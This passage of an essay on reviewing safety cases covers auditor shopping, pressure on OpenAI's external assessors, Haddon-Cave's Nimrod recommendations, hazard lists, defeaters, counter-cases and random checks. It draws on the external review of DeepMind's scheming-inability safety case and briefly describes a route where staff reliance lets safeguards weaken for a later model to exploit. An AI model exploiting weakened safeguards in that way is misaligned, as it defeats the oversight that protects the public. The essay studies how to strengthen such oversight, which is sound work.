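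That fear could affect a review even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an assessor are safe. The easiest precaution is to say only what the company has approved, so the assessor learns little that isn't in the documents. At Nimrod's home base, the people who could have corrected the safety case didn't know it existed. OpenAI's employees know the assessors are there, but many may decide it's safer to avoid them.

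Apollo's terms reinforce this caution. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. This helps if Apollo already knows whom to ask for, but not if the employee with worrying information is unknown to Apollo and doesn't want OpenAI to find out about the contact.

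The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with outsiders. OpenAI continued that work, and METR was one of the four organisations it chose in November.

### Could developers shop for a lenient auditor?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl, an independent policy analyst, compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle's safety. If the agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Strict agencies would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

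Scholl criticizes a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom under which developers would choose and hire government-licensed verifiers and get some protection from liability in return. California's IVOs are similar, though the legal benefit is weaker. BSA, a software trade group, also doubted that California's bill did enough to ensure IVOs were competent and credible, although it wanted the state to rely on national and international standards instead.

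Shopping for auditors could weaken audits even if nobody behaves dishonestly. Suppose three auditors each fail one developer in five, and a fourth fails one in twenty. If developers choose at random, about 16% of them fail. If they all choose the most lenient auditor, only 5% fail, although no auditor has lowered its standards and no developer has become safer. The three strict auditors then have no clients and a strong reason to relax their standards.

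Developers may not even need to switch auditors to put pressure on them. Very few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so an auditor with three such clients might depend on each for a third of its income. It would know, without being told, that an unwelcome report could lose it that income. AI auditors may be more exposed to this pressure than the rating agencies were, since the agencies had many more customers.

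The comparison is too harsh in another respect, at least for now. The banks needed a top rating to sell the bundles as the safest kind of investment. An AI developer can release a model in Illinois or California without a favourable audit, so it has less reason to look for a lenient auditor. It would have more reason if governments made market access depend on a pass, or if customers began to insist on one.

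Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, a remedy also proposed for the rating agencies. He objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve their methods. But he also argues that when clients choose their verifiers, the verifiers compete to be quick and cheap while doing the minimum the rules allow. If he's right about that, random assignment would lose little. The objection is a serious problem for Fathom, whose proposal relies on competition, but a much smaller one for a state that only wants honest audits.

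METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is a partial counterexample to the comparison. METR refused payment for its report, so it had no fee to lose, and it publicly revealed the scale of an embarrassing failure. OpenAI still invited METR back, which a company that wanted only lenient reviewers would not do.

Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent, though. METR and its partners depended on OpenAI for time and access, and still do. They had only six days on site, over three visits, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's. METR's proposed second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring requires both sides to agree on its scope, and Transluce hopes for a longer assessment with broader access in 2027. An evaluator that wants more access later has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Banning fees would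 not remove that incentive, but I have seen no evidence that it has softened any report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed answer to the problem. It proposes standard terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and calls for urgent exploration of ways to pay auditors other than through their clients. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of checking the methods the company had chosen. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

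Their proposal ranks audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would require auditors to have more access to private information and to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. OpenAI's four assessments are together too narrow to reach that level.

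Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if its recommendations are adopted. That doesn't make the safeguards wrong, since most of them would restrict auditors too. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence, and this creates a harder problem. More companies would submit to review, but a pass would also be worth a government contract, so companies would gain much more from shopping for a lenient auditor. The safeguards would therefore have to be in place before governments require audits.

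### What it costs to admit a weakness

Suppose a developer discovers a serious weakness that nobody outside the company knows about. Whether the developer gains by putting this in writing depends on the review arrangement.

Illinois law gives a developer the clearest reason to disclose a weakness if it has already caused a critical safety incident. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger, and can be fined if it doesn't. The Act also protects employees who disclose violations, so a developer that stays silent risks being found out. The annual audit, however, discourages disclosure, because the auditor should list any shortfall in compliance that the developer reports, and both the public and the attorney general will then learn of it. An honest auditor might have found the shortfall anyway, but a developer that expects a quick or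 friendly audit has a reason to wait and see whether the auditor finds it.

The incentives in Europe are mixed. The Code calls for developers to state the conditions under which their own argument would fail, so a report without doubts is visibly incomplete. A developer can't replace the AI Office with a more lenient reviewer either. But it may learn which admissions lead to questions and word its next report accordingly, much as BP adjusted its methods to the offshore regulator. California's legal benefit gives developers a reason to have an audit, and more reason to want a clean one. Under the White House accord, a company benefits mainly from appearing to cooperate.

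Goodfire's work for OpenAI probably rewards finding faults most directly. thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and it is the weakest of the four assessments as independent assurance. But its main readers are researchers who can still change the model, and a report with no findings would be of little use to them. Cullen wanted the company to be in their position. The public, who most need an independent opinion, will have to rely more on Apollo, METR and Transluce, whose findings could embarrass the company that gave them access.

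Acceptance may soon bring a much larger reward. In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. Under such a rule, an AI developer would for the first time lose money each day it waited for acceptance, as the owner of an idle oil platform does. If a stopped run cost $5 million a day, an invented but modest figure for a large computing cluster, a newly disclosed weakness that delayed acceptance by a week would cost $35 million. That is more than ten times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. The rule could also catch a dangerous model before anyone used it, which an audit after release cannot do. Much would depend on who accepted the case. The developer's own managers would be deciding whether to stop a project they had already paid for. An outside reviewer could be stricter, but the developer would have more reason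 to leave out a weakness than any AI developer has had so far.

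## Which review practices make an unsafe system harder to pass?

When an author has an incentive to leave a weakness out of a safety case, the reviewer must either find it or make leaving it out too risky. Because researchers have hardly tested how safety cases work, the evidence for most remedies is indirect. An author who mainly wants to pass can get around each one.

### Risk Cases and the SHAPED principles

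Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and the old name can lead people to assume safety. He also recommended that the armed services or their regulator write the cases in-house, with a major role for the crews and maintainers. Every case would follow six principles whose initials spell SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

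Most of these principles make it easier for somebody who knows the system to correct the document. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base could easily have done that because, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the full safety case was accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

Writing the case in-house is not enough. The ministry's own project team did the last phase of the Nimrod work and rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". An employee may also find it harder than a consultant to tell his commander that an aircraft should not fly. The more promising part of the proposal is the role for crews and maintainers, who know how people use the aircraft and have to fly in it.

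An author could satisfy all six principles on paper:

| Principle | How to satisfy it without learning anything |
|---|---|
| Succinct | Cut the awkward results first |
| Home-grown | Put an employee's name on a consultant's draft |
| Accessible | Post the case on a website that no crew member visits |
| Proportionate | Rate a hazard as minor, then use the rating to justify a brief study |
| Easy to understand | Replace a doubtful calculation with a confident summary |
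| Document-lite | Stop writing doubts down |

A page limit is the simplest way to enforce "succinct", but it has the weakness shown in the first row. American environmental statements became only modestly shorter after Congress limited their length, and nobody checked whether they got better. A regulator could reserve some of the permitted pages for the most serious doubts.

The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name. In its reply, reprinted in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the ministry said that renaming would "add confusion" and that it could achieve the intent without a new name. It accepted most of the other proposals about safety cases, at least in principle, but changed some of them. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each case. The ministry instead gave ownership of cases for aircraft in service to "duty holders", the commanders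 who answer for risks to life, and had the new Military Aviation Authority audit the cases. This was probably an improvement, since a regulator that owned the case would have been reviewing its own work. Manufacturers continued to write the initial case for a new design.

By 2012 the new rules were in place, and the MAA External Audit Panel found that crews and maintainers were increasingly involved. But the panel did not examine in detail whether the safety cases had become shorter or more consistent. The regulator had also never been fully staffed.

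Later audits were discouraging. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) reported that people still understood safety cases poorly, especially while the ministry was buying new aircraft. The teams that bought the equipment often still ran the safety cases, which concentrated on the equipment at the expense of matters such as training. In its manual, the Military Aviation Authority adds that a case was too often just a store of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim.

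Haddon-Cave proposed defining a safety case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to an acceptable level, and the ministry agreed to adopt this definition for aircraft. Yet the 2019 article returns to the old definition, which requires a "compelling" case that a system is safe.

The regulator responded by requiring a safety case from the concept stage onwards, with three further versions as the aircraft goes through purchase, test flying and service. The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1205* also says that reports should follow a consistent structure of claims, arguments and evidence. That should help reviewers notice when the argument linking claims to evidence is missing, but because the structure is compulsory, using it no longer suggests that the author was careful.

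### The reviewer's own list of hazards

A reviewer who starts with the author's hazard log will tend to focus on the hazards in it. She can avoid this by writing her own list first. Barrett and colleagues recommend a version of this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, where each reviewer works out alone how the system could cause harm, then discusses it with the others and compares the result with the developer's analysis.

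Two independent lists also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both people have missed, by the same method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the author's log contains 40 hazards and the reviewer thinks of 20, of which 16 are in the log. The log then contains 80% of the reviewer's hazards. If it also contains 80% of all hazards, the total is 40/0.8, or 50. The two lists together contain 44, so about six remain to be found. If only eight of the reviewer's hazards had been in the log, the same calculation would give a total of 100, with 48 still to find.

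The estimate is probably too low, because both people will think of the obvious hazards. It becomes useless if the reviewer reads the log before listing her own hazards. Perhaps 19 of her 20 will then match his, and the estimate will imply that he missed almost none.

The DeepMind review did not cleanly test this practice, because the team read the safety case before analysing the routes to harm and began that analysis with a group discussion. They still described routes that did not require the model to scheme. For example, staff might come to rely on an AI model so heavily that they let the company's safeguards weaken, which a later model could exploit.

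An author can prepare for such a comparison by writing very broad entries, such as "Gate injures a person", which would match almost anything a school governor could think of. The reviewer should therefore count a match only if the author has described the same cause. An author may also learn from earlier reviews which hazards the reviewer usually looks for, and cover those.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

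A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Looking for defeaters tests particular parts of the argument, whereas a list of hazards tests whether the author has looked widely enough. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, asks authors and reviewers to look for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Eliminative argumentation, which came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole argument this way, so that confidence in a claim comes from eliminating reasons to doubt it.

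The hazard log for the school gate includes a short argument of the kind these methods examine:

- **Claim:** A power cut will not delay an ambulance by more than two minutes.
- **Reason:** The caretaker can open the gate with the hand release.
- **Evidence:** He did so in a test, in under a minute.

One defeater is that the caretaker goes home at five, but the school hires out its hall until nine. The test result is still true, but it no longer supports the claim. The installer could put the release key in a break-glass box beside the gate and ask the people who hire the hall to try it. He could narrow the claim to school hours, which would be honest but wouldn't help anyone who has a heart attack in the evening. Or he could write that the school "will brief all users on emergency access" and mark the defeater as answered.

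The last option takes one sentence, and it turns a list of answered defeaters into another box to tick. Eliminative argumentation can express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. An author who has answered three out of five can reach eight out of ten by adding five doubts that he can dismiss immediately, while the original two remain unanswered.

A reviewer can make an unsafe system harder to pass by supplying some of the defeaters herself and asking what changed as a result of each answer. In the DeepMind review, two people each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. But strict reviewers can discourage candour. Barrett and colleagues criticised how DeepMind treated the defeaters its own authors published. The criticism was fair, but an author who had published no defeaters would have given the reviewers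 less to criticise.

In a counter-case, the reviewer combines her doubts into a structured argument that the author has not shown the system to be safe. For the gate, she might claim that the installer hasn't shown that an ambulance can get in during a power cut, and support it like this:

1. People use the school when the caretaker is away. The booking calendar shows events on three evenings a week.
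2. Nobody else has ever opened the gate by hand. The training record names only the caretaker.
3. The test was easier than a real power cut. The caretaker did it at eleven in the morning, in dry weather, and knew it was coming.

The break-glass box would provide a key but would not address the second or third point. The installer could answer the counter-case by switching off the power one winter evening and timing whoever happened to be in the hall. If the reviewer had instead sent him three separate queries, he might have replied to each with a sentence.

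A counter-case doesn't show that the gate is dangerous, and a reviewer who sets out to build one can become as biased as the safety case's author. Barrett and colleagues built three, one of them based on the claim that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on human oversight. They began with a range of plausible arguments and developed the most promising. Their project covered only one round of review, so we can't tell how well the counter-cases would have withstood a detailed reply from DeepMind.

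If regulators required counter-cases but let authors write them, an author could write a weak one and then rebut it. The reviewer therefore has to write the counter-case, or at least decide whether the author has answered it.

### When people don't know what their audience thinks

These practices all depend on the reviewer finding the flaw. Psychologists have studied whether review can also make authors more critical of their own work. In their experiments, "accountability" means that people expect to have to justify their views or decisions to someone else.

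The effect of accountability on judgement varies greatly with how it is arranged. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens mental biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

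Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 study by Tetlock. People who expected to justify themselves to someone they knew to be liberal or conservative shifted their stated views towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know their audience's views didn't shift their own, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate a critic's objections.

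Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this again and added a condition that matters for safety cases. They asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition fees and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. In half of the conditions, people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before committing to a position, and in the other half they did so afterwards.

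The researchers rated how complex the thoughts were. A person who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric got the lowest score, while one who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored higher. As the researchers predicted, people who knew their audience's views shifted towards them, people who didn't know were more self-critical, and those who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort justifying it.

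An author who writes a safety case for a finished design is in much the same position as this last group. Timing also mattered in an experiment about a murder trial, which Psych Safety describes. People who learned that they would have to justify their verdict relied less on preconceptions when they weighed the evidence, but only if they learned this before seeing it. If authors behave similarly, telling them about a review after they have finished their analysis will do little to improve it.

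A hostile review at that stage could even do harm. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers had already backed a failing policy. They were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. So a reviewer who sets out to show that a system is unsafe may find more faults but also make the author more stubborn about them.

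Later work supports the finding about conformity more than the one about self-criticism. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with advertising professionals. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. BP's engineers adapted their method to the offshore regulator in a similar way.

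The experiments don't show that regulators should keep their criteria secret. Tetlock's participants learned which opinion their audience held, whereas a safety author already knows which conclusion he wants and can learn from published criteria what would justify it. Complex thoughts aren't necessarily correct, and the participants had five minutes to write about each issue and couldn't hire consultants. An author who is unsure of the standard can also protect himself by adding pages, as Britain's nuclear operators do.

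The best compromise is probably to publish the standard for acceptance but keep the reviewers' questions unpredictable. The governors can tell the installer that the gate must not close on a child of any age, but not which child they will ask about. They could also change reviewers from time to time, because an author who deals with the same reviewer for years will learn her views even if she hides them carefully.

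It also matters what the author has to justify. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain that an agency can hold intelligence analysts accountable for how they reach a conclusion or for whether it is correct, and that the choice may change how analysts think or only what they say. When accidents are rare, outcomes come too late and too seldom to judge an author by, so reviewers have to ask how the author reached the conclusion.

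Authors who must justify their process can play safe by following an approved procedure to the letter, a danger that Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, call excessive conformity. In forecasting experiments, people judged on both process and outcomes were more accurate than those judged on process alone. Reviewers could do something similar by going back to old cases and comparing the predicted rates of leaks or failures with what happened. For the Nimrod, this comparison would have shown within weeks that the predicted leak rate was wrong.

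### Checks the author can't predict

Haddon-Cave began a 2017 speech on safety cases with a joke about a convent school. A nun puts a note beside a bowl of apples: "Take only one. God is watching." A pupil puts another note beside the cookies at the other end of the counter, telling everyone to take as many as they like because God is watching the apples.

An author who knows which evidence the reviewer will examine can neglect the rest. Suppose a safety case relies on 200 pieces of evidence and the reviewer has time to check ten. If she announces which ten, the author has no reason to worry about the other 190. If she picks ten at random and doesn't say which, each piece has a 5% chance of being checked. A shortcut that would delay the author by 30 days if she found it then delays him by 1.5 days on average, so it is worth taking only if it saves him more than that.

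The reviewer is more likely to find a fault when faults are common. If 20 of the 200 items are faulty, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one is faulty, her chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore good at exposing general carelessness but poor at finding a single fatal mistake in an otherwise careful case. She might use half of her checks on the hazards that could kill people and choose the rest at random.

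Checking the paperwork would also miss most of what is wrong with the closed entry for the insulin pump, because its 200 test records are all genuine. The reviewer learns more by asking someone to repeat a test in front of her with one condition changed. Authors may then press for advance notice, citing site access or confidentiality, and some of these requests will be reasonable. But each day of notice gives them time to prepare the part of the system she will see.

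### Credit for admitting a weakness

Checks make it riskier to hide a weakness, and a regulator can also reduce the delay caused by disclosing one. Suppose an author has found a weakness that would delay his project by ten days if he disclosed it. If he hides it, there is a 20% chance that the reviewer will find it anyway. He gains by disclosing it only if being caught would delay him by more than 50 days (10/0.2). If the reviewer deals with disclosed weaknesses first and cuts the delay to four days, that threshold falls to 20 days. The author then also has less reason to avoid looking for weaknesses.

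Credit for admitting flaws could be a faster decision, a smaller fine or fewer random checks next time, but it should not include permission to run an unsafe system. At present, candour can count against a developer. When Anthropic admitted that one of its experiments was flawed, METR became more suspicious of the others.

Developers could exploit such a scheme by confessing to harmless faults. As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues recommend asking the developer which parts of its case are weakest, ideally after the reviewers have made their own judgement. If the developer leaves out a serious problem that the reviewers found, the reviewers can ask why. This method can't expose a weakness that only the developer could know about, so it also needs the threat of a penalty.

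After the Nimrod inquiry, the Ministry of Defence accepted in principle Haddon-Cave's recommendation that it seek repayment from BAE Systems for the safety case, according to the MAA External Audit Panel. But the safety case had cost little more than £400,000, so even full repayment would have been a small penalty for a company of that size.

*How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* reports an experiment in which people judged themselves less flatteringly when they were identifiable and expected to be evaluated, because they paid more attention to their own weaknesses. This suggests that a safety case should name the engineers responsible for each part. Barrett and colleagues instead prefer to treat the organisation as the author and want a culture without blame. The two approaches may suit different stages of the work. An engineer who knows he must explain his analysis may examine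 it more critically, but he has good reason to keep his findings to himself if he expects to be punished for them.

### Publication and its price

A published safety case can have far more readers than a regulator could employ, and some of them will know things the regulator doesn't. Barrett and colleagues therefore favour open review even when some of the evidence must stay confidential. They want the developer to say that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

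They also worry that publishing criticism of a safety case could discourage AI developers from sharing such cases in future. They tried to limit this risk by keeping the criticism constructive and basing it on evidence.

The worry is reasonable because publication is often voluntary. DeepMind released its argument and its tests, and reviewers responded with a long list of faults. A developer that published nothing would have given them nothing to criticise. Staying silent wouldn't protect a developer if readers took silence as a sign of something worse, as the theory of unravelling assumes, but that works only if customers, journalists and governments notice who hasn't published. Reviewers could help by naming those companies in the same report. A legal duty to publish would remove the choice, but it would encourage developers to publish as little as the law allowed.

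A developer can also publish something too vague to criticise or, as DeepMind did, leave its purpose unclear. The next developer may label its case "exploratory" to avoid the stricter standard for a release decision. Reviewers could ask developers to state the label and the release decision together, so that no company could rely on a document in private while calling it research in public.

### Fairness to authors and the cost in reviewers' time

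Unpredictable review can be unfair to honest authors and hard to plan for. When a reviewer checks ten items at random, one of two equally careless companies can pass by chance while the other loses a month. Reviewers who build their own counter-cases will also disagree with one another, and a company can't plan for an objection nobody has thought of yet. Fingleton has a fair complaint about regulators who say "not good enough" without saying what would be. A reviewer can reduce the unfairness without revealing in advance where she will look, by publishing the standard, giving reasons for every refusal and allowing an appeal.

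The reviewer's time may be the tighter constraint. The DeepMind review took about 78 working days in total. A regulator with ten reviewers, each working 220 days a year, could complete about 28 such reviews annually. If every case needed three rounds of the same length, it could complete nine cases.

When Barrett and colleagues first read DeepMind's safety case, before any structured analysis, they noticed many of the problems they later described in detail. Members with more relevant experience noticed more. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. The team thought that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

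Early rejection saves the reviewer weeks, but it also tells the author what to fix. This helps if the author fixes the system. An author who revises only the document learns a little more from each rejection about what the reviewer will accept, and after enough attempts may pass with the system unchanged. The reviewer can guard against this by keeping every version of the document, asking what has changed in the system since the last one, and drawing a new set of random checks each time.
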